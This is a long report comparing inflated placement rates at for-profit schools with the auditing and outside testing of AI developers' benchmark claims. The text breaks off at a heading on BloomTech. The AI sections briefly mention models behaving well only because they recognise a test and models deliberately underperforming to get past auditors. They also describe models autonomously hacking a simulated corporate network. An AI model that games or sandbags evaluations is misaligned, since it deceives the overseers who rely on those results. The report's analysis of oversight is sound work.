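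Half of the reported jobs is a large sample for an audit. If a programme reports 40 jobs and 4 are false, a random check of 20 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false job. If only one is false, the chance of finding it is 50%.

After choosing the sample, the firm may not alter it "in an effort to get better results". Without this rule, a firm that couldn't reach 5 of 20 graduates could replace them with 5 who answered the phone. That could remove fake jobs from the sample, since an employer that doesn't exist can't be reached. ACCSC instead has a separate category for jobs the firm couldn't verify. Some genuine jobs end up there too, because some employers send all such enquiries to an outside company.

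A record counts as correct if the employer matches, the start date is within 45 days of the one in the school's file, and the job title is substantially the same. An unpaid position counts as incorrect, so the tryouts at Paramount Services would have failed this check. Heald's accounting graduate at Taco Bell could have passed it, because the caller confirms the job but does not judge whether it relates to the training.

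The check also cannot detect a graduate whom the school wrongly excluded, because the firm samples only graduates the school counted as employed. In Heald's medical assisting programme, which claimed a placement rate of 100%, such a firm would have called at least 26 of the 51 graduates recorded as placed and none of the 38 recorded as unavailable for work. If all 26 jobs had been real, the 100% rate would have passed the check. Calling a few of the excluded graduates as well would fix this. If 20 of the 38 had been looking for work, calling 5 of the 38 at random would have had a 98% chance of reaching at least one of those 20.

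The school hires the firm that verifies its placements, so the firm has a reason to please the school. ACCSC tries to limit this by barring the firm from selling the school any other services and requiring it to disclose past ties to schools that closed or lost their accreditation. ACCSC also has a third party run a random check every year, so a school may also be checked by a firm it didn't choose.

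### Why ACICS missed the inflation at Everest

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), one of the largest accreditors in the United States with 725 institutions in 2016, accredited many of Corinthian's Everest campuses, though not Heald. California Attorney General Kamala Harris wrote to the Department of Education that a court had found Corinthian's published placement rates systematically false from at least 2009 (California Attorney General, 2016). California had sued Corinthian in October 2013, but the Everest campuses ACICS accredited in the state kept their accreditation until they closed in April 2015.

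ACICS had even praised some of these schools. Miller (2016), in *ACICS Must Go*, counted 90 cases between 2010 and 2015 in which it put a campus on its "honor roll" around the time that state or federal officials were investigating the owner. Two were Corinthian campuses, honoured in November 2014, about five months after the Department began the process that forced the company to wind down. Miller was arguing for ACICS to lose its powers, and most of the investigations he counted ended without a finding or admission of fault. But ACICS gave the honours for an excellent understanding of the accreditation process, which a school can have even if its placement rates are false.

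Staff at the U.S. Department of Education recommended in June 2016 that the Department stop recognizing ACICS, citing "a widespread problem" with ACICS schools "providing unverifiable or false data" (Fortune, 2016). The Department's later defence of ACICS, the *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018), concedes that ACICS had relied on figures that schools reported themselves and had independently checked them only when a school's accreditation came up for renewal or during occasional visits. It says this "may have been the fatal flaw" in ACICS's method.

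The same official argued that the Department had singled ACICS out, since other accreditors had also missed false rates, including Heald's. The official also noted that schools hide deliberate fraud from their accreditors, and that nobody had measured how many errors an honest school's records usually contain. These are reasonable points, but they suggest that accreditors in general were not equipped to catch a school that lied to them.

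ACICS then built a much better system. From 2017, schools uploaded their placements every month, while graduates were still easy to reach, and ACICS checked at least 20% of those placements. It emailed the graduate and the employer up to three times over two weeks, and recorded the IP address of each reply to catch schools that answered on a graduate's behalf. If nobody replied or the answers conflicted, the school could not count the placement until it resolved the problem. About 80% of those contacted responded. On site visits, a reviewer also tried to phone up to 100% of the graduates the school had reported as placed. Like ACCSC's check, though, this one started from the placements a school claimed.

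ACICS could trace individual placements under the better system, but it had still apparently approved a university that wasn't operating. One of the inquiries into ACICS began when USA Today reported that the university appeared to have no students, teachers or premises. The U.S. Department of Education (2021) withdrew its recognition of ACICS in June 2021 after finding that it failed seven of the requirements for accreditors, including those on monitoring and site visits.

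### What an AI auditor needs to see

The AI equivalent of a placement file is the record of a test run, which includes the model version, the settings, what the model did, and how the grader scored it. An auditor with these records can recalculate a score and check the exclusions. But the developer could still hand over only the records of its best run.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

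| Level | What the auditor can examine | Time and estimated cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between the documents and what staff really do |
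| 2: moderate | Parts of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Every model, the training data, and any process or decision | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
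| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself, with surprise inspections by several teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A level 1 audit takes roughly as much on trust as the first stage of the ABA's audits. The auditor runs its own tests, which the ABA's auditors could not do, but relies heavily on the company's statements about everything else. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

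Level 2 matters most for the distortions described earlier. An auditor at this level reruns a sample of the company's tests and looks at its logs, so the auditor has a good chance of noticing that the company tested 27 versions and published results for only one. The auditor also checks that customers get the same model that was audited, which would have exposed the Llama 4 Maverick substitution.

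A law school auditor can compare a school's report with a list of everyone who graduated. AI developers have no such list of test runs, but every run uses computing time. An auditor who can see how a company used its computers can spot large gaps between that use and the runs the company disclosed. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it technically difficult, so at the lower levels auditors will mostly have to accept the company's word. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon.

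An auditor can examine one product correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. A developer may run internal models with wider permissions than the public one, or change a product's filters a week after the audit. ACCSC, which accredits career schools, deals with a similar problem by sampling every programme separately, so that a school can't offer only its best one.

An audit should also cover the launch announcement. Flatiron had outside auditors for its longer outcomes report, but it advertised the 98.5% figure without the report. Even a perfect audit of test records cannot show whether a model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

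Brundage and colleagues want more auditing, and several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that would do it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a reason to treat the cost estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain, with more care, but it doesn't weaken the account of what each kind of access can reveal.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

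OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to check | Who sees the records | Who publishes |
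|---|---|---|---|
| ABA audit, class of 2015 | The auditor, at random | The auditor, but only the school's files | The ABA, without naming schools |
| ACCSC verification | The outside firm, among graduates reported as placed | The outside firm, which also contacts graduates or employers | Nobody; the report goes to ACCSC |
| METR at Anthropic | Largely METR, through access like an employee's | Six METR staff | METR, after narrow redactions |
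| Assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor and OpenAI together | Each assessor, within its agreed scope | The assessors, after redactions and possibly a delay |

Both AI arrangements handle publication better than the school audits did. The ABA didn't name even the schools with the worst results, while METR can publish a critical report that names Anthropic.

Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on scope. An evaluator with an employee's access can come across a problem that nobody thought to put in a contract, whereas an agreed scope may exclude it, much as a placement audit might leave out graduates marked "unavailable". OpenAI's arrangement brings in four organizations with different skills, so one may notice what another overlooks. A narrow scope can also make sense if it lets an assessor study one subject in depth. The published reports should state the scope clearly so readers know what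 the evaluators did not examine.

Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so if it had asked for a two-month delay to a report on the older model, customers would have read it only after the newer model came out. A company sometimes needs a short delay, for example to fix a security hole, but a fixed maximum would prevent it from using delays to hide bad news.

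The comparison with bank examiners makes Anthropic look a little better than it should. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR took no payment for its earlier review of Mythos 5.2, which removes one reason to be lenient, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

Still, outside scrutiny has already helped, because a request for records can make a company look at them properly for the first time. Anthropic found one of the break-ins only while collecting material for METR.

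### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Both arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can examine things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but it is poorly suited to test scores. ACICS failed partly because it checked placements only at long intervals, and an AI developer may release several models between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents, plus automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

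The federal deadline is much closer. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for appointing auditors. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor should check. It could pick a firm whose view of the job suits the company, or sign a contract too narrow to cover the standards. The companies could avoid this by signing short initial contracts and revising them in February.

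Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors will probably depend on them for fees, as ACCSC's verifying firms depend on schools. The accord's organizers could easily copy ACCSC's remedies by barring an auditor from selling the company other services, forbidding it to change a sample after drawing it, and commissioning a few random checks of their own each year.

The law schools' experience also suggests how to interpret the first AI audits. Half of the ten schools failed in the first year, partly because they had never had to keep such records. If AI developers can't document many of their published scores, that will be a good reason to keep better records, but it won't show that the scores were false.

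### Confidentiality, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have good reasons to keep some records secret. A test log may contain instructions for making a weapon, and stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Companies planning a merger manage a similar risk by letting a small, separate team read each other's secrets under strict conditions. AI auditors could work under similar conditions, on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Brundage and colleagues describe software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it, though only on small systems.

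The test environment should also hide the auditor's tests from the developer. A company that can see the tests can train its next model on them.

Auditors can publish their conclusions while keeping the underlying records confidential. The ABA could have published each school's compliance rate and still protected every graduate's privacy. Similarly, an AI auditor could remove a dangerous prompt from its report and still state that the developer's claim failed. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

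Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Even the $300,000 for level 1 would be a significant expense for a small developer, which is a reason to reserve the expensive levels for the most advanced models. Time may be the bigger problem. A thorough audit that takes four months can't inform a decision about whether to release a model next week, so auditors need to be inside the company before the model is finished. That favours standing arrangements like METR's over a new contract for each release.

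The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. METR is already part of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements, and six companies now need auditors within weeks. Specialists can share the work under one lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit, and big accounting or security firms can probably handle tasks such as checking access controls. Few of those firms will know how to detect a model deliberately underperforming on a test. If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of skilled auditors, some companies will get an audit that checks only whether documents exist, as the ABA's first stage did.

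Relying on a few auditors also makes each one's mistakes more harmful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a public body to supervise AI auditors and disqualify bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The Department of Education already supervised accreditors in this way, and its handling of ACICS shows how slowly supervision can work. The Department withdrew recognition from ACICS in December 2016. In March 2018 a federal court sent the case back because officials had ignored relevant evidence, including ACICS's new system for verifying placements. The Department restored recognition the following month and withdrew it again only in June 2021. A supervisor of AI auditors would need clear grounds for disqualification and a deadline for deciding, because developers would release many new models in the four and a half years the ACICS case took.

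## Can outside measurement replace self-reported numbers?

Outside measurement can replace a school's own figures for many career programmes, because the US government can use tax records to work out what graduates earn. Outsiders can also test any AI model already on sale, but they need the developer's help to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off. Even a fully independent AI score is less informative to a buyer than graduates' earnings are to a prospective student.

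An outsider can calculate a school's placement figure from separate data, without relying on the school's own figure as an auditor does when checking it for errors. Alexus Dutchess claimed to have hired 176 graduates of Everest's Texas campus. An auditor who phoned the owner might have believed the claim, but tax records would have shown that the business paid none of them.

### How the government measures graduates' earnings

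In 2015 the Department of Education launched the College Scorecard, a public website that compares colleges by cost, graduation rate and later earnings. At first it gave one earnings figure per college, students' median earnings ten years after they enrolled. The Department later added figures for individual fields of study.

Schools report which students finished which programme, but not what those students earn. The U.S. Department of Education uses Social Security numbers to match graduates who received federal aid to IRS tax records, then calculates median earnings for each programme.

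Measuring earnings avoids the problem that stopped the expert panel in 2011, which wanted a common placement rate but found that federal records don't show occupations. Nobody has to decide whether a job is related to the training. Heald's accounting graduate would be counted with her pay from Taco Bell, and a graduate whose only job was two days of moving computers would be counted with two days' pay.

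It still matters when earnings are measured. The field-of-study figures at first covered only the first year after graduation, according to NAICU (2019), an association of private nonprofit colleges. The U.S. Department of Education's *Change Log* for March 2026 lists earnings four years after graduation. Graduates have had time to settle into a career by then, but the figures are also three years older.

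### From gainful employment rules to an earnings test

Federal law requires most career programmes to prepare students for "gainful employment" but doesn't define the phrase. The Department of Education first defined it by graduates' debts and earnings in 2011, and a federal court struck down most of that rule a year later. The Department adopted another version in 2014, rescinded it in 2019 under the first Trump administration, and issued a new one in 2023. The 2023 rule tested graduates' loan payments against their earnings, and their earnings against those of people with only a high school diploma.

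In July 2025 Congress included an earnings test in a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Century Foundation's *Congress's College Accountability Statute Has Cracks* argued that the 2023 rule could work alongside it. The Department of Education instead dropped that rule's debt test in a final rule of July 2026 and kept a single earnings test for nearly all programmes that receive federal aid. An undergraduate programme's graduates must earn more than people with only a high school diploma, and a graduate programme's must earn more than people with a bachelor's degree. The Department will use median earnings in the fourth tax year after graduation. A programme that fails in two out of three years loses access to federal student loans.

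Dropping the debt test lets some poor programmes through. Suppose a course's typical graduate earns $36,000 and pays $4,000 a year on student loans, while a typical high school graduate earns $33,000. The course passes, although after loan payments its typical graduate has $1,000 a year less than a high school graduate with no student debt. The Department expects more for-profit programmes to remain eligible than under the 2023 rule. TICAS, the advocacy group that had called for common placement definitions, says in *Department of Education’s Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard* that the Department "significantly watered down" what Congress intended.

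The new test also has a denominator problem similar to Heald's. The median covers only graduates who are working and not enrolled in further study, so it leaves out people with no job. In an invented class of 100, 40 graduates have no job, and the other 60 earn amounts spread evenly between $10,000 and $60,000. The median for those with jobs is $35,000, which beats a benchmark of $33,000, but the median for all 100 is about $18,000. Unlike Heald, a school under this test can't decide who counts as jobless, but a course that leaves many graduates without work can still pass. The Department could fix this easily, since one of its 2026 data files already includes people who aren't working.

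As of December 2026, no programme has lost its loans under this test. Most of the rule takes effect on 1 July 2027. Nixon Peabody, a law firm, expects the first earnings calculations that year (*Department of Education finalizes OBBB higher ed accountability rule*, 2026). Because a programme has to fail twice, it probably can't lose its loans before 2028.

### What tax records showed about for-profit certificates

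The earnings test compares graduates with a fixed benchmark, so it can't show how much a course helped them. Cellini and Turner came closer to measuring that in *Gainfully Employed?* (2019). They linked education and tax records for more than a million students who had received federal aid and left their courses between 2006 and 2008. They then compared students who took certificate courses at for-profit schools with similar students who took them at public colleges.

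The economists used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's earnings changed rather than how much each group earned at the end. Suppose for-profit students earned $15,000 before the course and $18,000 afterwards, while public college students went from $16,000 to $21,000. The for-profit students end up $3,000 behind, but $1,000 of that gap existed before anyone enrolled. The estimated difference between the courses is therefore $2,000.

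Cellini and Turner found that the for-profit students were 1.5 percentage points less likely than the public college students to have a job afterwards, and that those with jobs earned 11% less. Together, these effects make the gap in average earnings larger when people without work are included. For example, if 80% of the public college students worked and earned $25,000 on average, the average for the whole group would be $20,000. Among the for-profit students, 78.5% would work and earn $22,250 on average, so the average for the whole group would be about $17,500, roughly 13% lower.

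The for-profit students may still have differed from the others in ways the matching missed, such as how urgently they needed work. But a school could not have influenced the result by relabelling its graduates, and an average over so many people is unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't identify the worst schools, so it would not have helped an applicant choose between Everest and a better for-profit school nearby.

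Few outsiders could have done this research. Turner worked in the Treasury's tax analysis office at the time, and an ordinary researcher can't simply request a million people's tax records.

### What earnings data leave out

The earnings data are old by the time they are published. One file the Department of Education published in 2026 covers people who graduated between 2017 and 2019. A school may have changed its teachers or owner since then. A school's own placement rate is much more recent, which is a good reason to keep collecting it even where earnings data exist.

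Official earnings data leave out students who pay without federal aid, so most coding bootcamps have no official figures. Applicants to BloomTech had only the school's advertised job placement rates, and the new federal test would not have changed that.

Small programmes are missing too. According to its documentation, the College Scorecard pools two years of graduates to make the figures more stable, and omits groups of fewer than 30 from the figures meant for the public. The Pennsylvania automotive course that five students started would not have had its own figure. The documentation also says that branches sharing a federal identification number get the same average, which would conceal a weak campus's results if the other branches did better.

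The most serious limit is that earnings depend heavily on who enrols. DeVry's adult students often had jobs in their field already, so their earnings would have looked good four years later even if they had learned nothing. If the federal benchmark is $33,000, a school that raises its students' earnings from $18,000 to $31,000 fails, while a school whose students already earned $45,000 and return to the same jobs passes, despite doing far less for them. Schools could respond by admitting fewer poor students, as job training centres had an incentive to do.

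Tax records can miss income as well. For now, the Department of Education won't pass or fail programmes that train people for tipped jobs if the earnings data are from 2025 or earlier, presumably because graduates may not have reported all their tips.

Still, these weaknesses differ from those of a self-reported placement rate, because a school that changes whom it admits still can't alter IRS records. The Department has also blocked one way around the test. A school that loses loans for a failing programme can't get them for a closely related one under another name during the two years of ineligibility.

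### Who measures AI models

No agency holds records of how well AI models work the way the IRS holds records of people's earnings, so outsiders have to run tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about its first two years. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, started as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

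The two now differ most in what they publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the US centre to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that its staff were answering to the White House. That makes the centre independent of the developers but not of politicians who may want American companies to look good.

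The White House also finalized voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official would not immediately say which measures the government would use or how it would report the results. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still secret. The College Scorecard is useful largely because anyone can look at it. There may be sound security reasons for withholding details of the AI tests, but customers can't use results that the government doesn't publish.

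Private organizations fill part of this gap. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can buy access to models as customers do. They run many models through the same tests with the same setup and publish the scores, so their comparisons are usually fairer than a launch chart that combines scores from several sources. Epoch AI's score for o3 on FrontierMath was far below OpenAI's. But both organizations mostly test models that anyone can buy, with the safeguards on, so they are better placed to check capability claims than safety claims.

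Budgets also limit outside evaluators. At the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.2, a test of 300 tasks would cost about $8,000. Running it five times to measure the margin of error would cost about $40,000, and evaluators would have to pay for testing again with every new model.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

A held-out test avoids contamination because the developer has not seen its questions. In July 2026, NIST introduced a platform that grades models on data the agency doesn't share with developers in advance (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, CAISSI and Scale AI released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both harmless and dangerous purposes.

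Scale tested about 30 models on it. On average, they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely shared ones. Scale has a financial interest in this claim because it sells such tests, but OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified supports it.

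A held-out test is hard to keep secret from the developer. Unless a model's weights are public, the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle save them. Contracts can forbid this, and testers can retire questions after using them, but writing new ones takes time and money.

### An outside test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

*OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI first said only that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra, then confirmed the rating in September 2026. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

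On 1 December the UK institute published a test of that kind of attack. It had spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for it, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. The institute gave the models no guidance beyond that objective.

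| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In the spring, the best model had completed the institute's older and much easier network test in only 3 of 10 attempts.

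Twelve successes out of twelve are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate on this network, at least 78% with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra's figure leaves out runs that didn't finish. If there was one such run and it counted as a failure, the score would be 11 out of 12, or 92%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

This is strong confirmation from a tester with no product to sell, but the developer had already made public the finding, which called for more safeguards. An outside test would be even more useful when a developer says its model is *not* dangerous. That is harder to confirm than a dangerous capability, because a model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

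### What testers still need from developers

The IRS can count a graduate's wages without the school's permission, but the UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British could test them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By mid-October the administration had reportedly dropped its objection (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, but for several weeks its access had depended on the US government, to which it isn't accountable.

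Testers also depend on the developer to supply the right version of a model. For Zero Energy, the institute needed models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, and customers can't buy those. It tested a prerelease version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers have to trust that OpenAI didn't change the model before launch, as it did with o3. A tester could check this by repeating a few runs on the released model with the safeguards off, but OpenAI would have to agree to that too.

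Running Zero Energy was cheap compared with building it. At the median prices, the 23 successful runs used less than $7,000 worth of computing, while the network took a team five months to design, build and secure. The first models to solve it did so in every completed run, so the institute now needs a harder network. Governments can pay for its development more easily than a small nonprofit can, and developers could contribute to a common fund without choosing which tests it pays for.

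Time before release is the tightest constraint. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A typical run with the earlier GPT-6 Astra took almost two days, so a tester with four days can fit in only two runs back to back and has to run many copies of the network at once. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra soon after the test, and the institute published its results about two weeks after the launch, so early customers had to rely on OpenAI's own statement of the rating.

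Open-weight models are an exception. A tester with enough computing power can remove the safeguards from one and test it for as long as necessary. The UK institute tests these models too, but a developer can't recall a version it has released if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Accurate scores that still mislead

Students mostly take vocational courses to earn more, so their earnings are close to the outcome they care about. People who buy AI models mostly want results such as working software, correct invoices or a secure network, and a benchmark score is only a proxy for those. Even if an independent tester measures the score perfectly, the buyer can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

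GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy, a hardened test network, for $168, but this doesn't show that a company's own network would fall just as easily. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. No person or AI was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was switched off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

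Other differences may have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines and no employees whom an attacker could trick, and many real networks have plenty of both. The simulated company also had no cloud services, which most companies rely on. So it is hard to say whether 12 out of 12 overstates or understates the danger to a typical company.

Another outside test of GPT-6 Astra produced much lower numbers. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test based on real software and hardware, and none of the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the hard ones. Both sets of results may be correct, and both show a large improvement over the older model. But a reader would probably conclude from the UK result alone that the model could get into almost anything, and might conclude from Irregular's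 alone that good defences still usually hold.

AI tests have one advantage over earnings data. Every model faces the same tasks, so a difference in scores comes from the models or the test setup, whereas a difference in earnings may come from the students rather than the school. The drawback is that benchmarks measure only a substitute for the outcome that matters, while earnings are roughly the right outcome for judging a school.

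A company could measure a model's effect itself by giving the model to a random half of its staff and comparing how much useful work each half finishes. The government did something similar for job training by admitting some applicants at random, but that experiment took seven years. A company might finish in six months, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

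## Did penalties work for schools, and what can be enforced against AI developers?

Penalties seldom made schools pay for more than a small part of the harm their inflated placement figures caused. The company that received the largest penalties was already bankrupt, and taxpayers covered most of its students' losses. Leading AI developers could afford large fines, but the main US laws that apply to their test results carry either no fine for a first offence or a fine of at most $1 million.

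| Company | What authorities imposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Corinthian | $29.7 million fine (2015); judgment of about $1.17 billion (2016) | Bankruptcy; the government cancelled $5.8 billion of loans in 2022 |
| Career Education Corporation | Settlement of about $10 million (2013) | $9.25 million set aside for former students |
| DeVry | $100 million federal settlement (2016) | Over $49 million in refund cheques in 2017; the rest was debt relief |
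| DeVry | Demand for nearly $24 million to cover cancelled loans (2022) | A judge paused it in 2023; DeVry sued |
| BloomTech and its chief executive | $164,235 in penalties (2024) | Lending bans; some students' contracts cancelled or reduced |

### Corinthian had no money left

The fine for Heald's 947 misstated placement rates was $29.7 million, according to Higher Ed Dive, or about $31,000 per rate. Corinthian closed its last campuses the same month and went bankrupt. It listed $143 million in liabilities and $19 million in assets, which was less than the fine alone, according to The Week's *Department of Education forgiving $171 million in debt owed by students*.

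California's judgment the following year included $820 million for students. It was a default judgment, because nobody defended the company in court. BuzzFeed wrote that Corinthian would almost certainly never pay, because creditors had already taken what little was left. The bankruptcy plan set aside $4.3 million for former students, about half a percent of what the judge later awarded them. That money was mainly meant to help them fight for loan relief, for example by suing the Department of Education.

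The relief eventually came from the government, under a rule called borrower defense, which lets the U.S. Department of Education cancel the federal loans of students whose college misled them. The Department's *Education Department Approves $5.8 Billion Group Discharge to Cancel all Remaining Loans* announced in June 2022 that 560,000 people would have an average of about $10,400 each canceled. California had sued Corinthian almost nine years earlier. Part of the delay was political. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta* (2022) blames the Department for halting its work on claims after the change of president in 2017, when more than 50,000 applications were pending. California sued the Department over this, so it isn't a neutral source, but the dates support its account.

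The $5.8 billion covers every remaining federal loan for a Corinthian campus since 1995, including loans to people who never complained. The Department had also found that the company misled students about transferring credits, so the total can't be attributed to false placement rates alone. Still, the public paid almost 200 times the amount of the fine.

In 2019 Corinthian's former chief executive agreed to pay $80,000 and its former finance chief $20,000, sums that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2019) called "shockingly small". Neither admitted wrongdoing. The SEC, the regulator that protects investors, had accused them of failing to disclose risks to the company's main source of revenue (*Jack D. Massimino and Robert C. Owen*, 2019). The case was not about placement rates. Corinthian's shareholders therefore had a regulator pursuing its executives personally, but its students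 did not.

### DeVry could pay, but its students got very different amounts

DeVry was still in business when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued it over the 90% claim. In a December 2016 settlement (*Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff, v. DeVry Education Group Inc*), DeVry paid $49.4 million in cash and gave $50.6 million in debt relief. About $30 million of the relief was for unpaid loans the school itself had made, according to ABA Journal's *DeVry agrees to $100M settlement in FTC suit*. Some of those loans might never have been repaid, so the settlement probably cost DeVry less than $100 million. DeVry neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

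The law firm Constantine Cannon (2017) reported that the FTC mailed 173,000 refund cheques in July 2017, which works out at about $285 each. In February 2022 the Department of Education cancelled $71.7 million in loans for about 1,800 former DeVry students who had relied on the same claim, or about $40,000 each. The Department has since approved more cancellations, but the amount a student received still depended far more on which programme compensated her than on what DeVry had told her.

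The Department also tried to make DeVry pay for the cancelled loans, telling the school in August 2022 that it owed nearly $24 million. DeVry sued, and in October 2023 an administrative judge paused the collection, Higher Ed Dive reported. DeVry's former parent company had sold the school in 2018 and agreed to cover the buyer's losses from such claims for five years, according to Federal Student Aid, the Department's loan office. In a January 2025 statement, DeVry University (2025) called any allegation that it had misled students "unsubstantiated and wrong" and pointed out that the advertising dated from a previous owner. The Department cancelled the students' loans while the dispute over who should pay for them was still in court.

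The government's legal position has since weakened. Congress suspended the newest borrower defense rules for loans made before July 2035 and revived an older version, according to Thompson Coburn's *Higher Education Litigation Summary* (2025). The suspended rules had let the Department judge similar claims as a group. The Department has also decided not to recover $72 million in cancelled loans from another school, Ashford University, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Schools have little to fear from the cancellation of their students' loans if they don't expect to have to repay the government.

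DeVry's non-financial obligations cost less and were more direct. The Christian Science Monitor's *DeVry University agrees to $100 million settlement over misleading ads* reports that in October 2016 DeVry agreed with the Department of Education to stop using the 90% figure, to post a prominent notice on its website that the claim was unsubstantiated, and to provide a $68 million letter of credit, a bank's guarantee that the Department could draw on. Such a guarantee would have helped with Corinthian, because the Department would have secured the money before the school ran out. But DeVry's advertising campaign was already over, and the applicants whom the notice might have helped had long since enrolled.

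Career Education Corporation's settlement went further by requiring the company to hire an outside firm to verify all its placement rates for three years, according to ABA Journal's *For-profit school strikes $10M settlement deal over charges it inflated job-placement rates*.

### BloomTech paid 1.3% of its penalty

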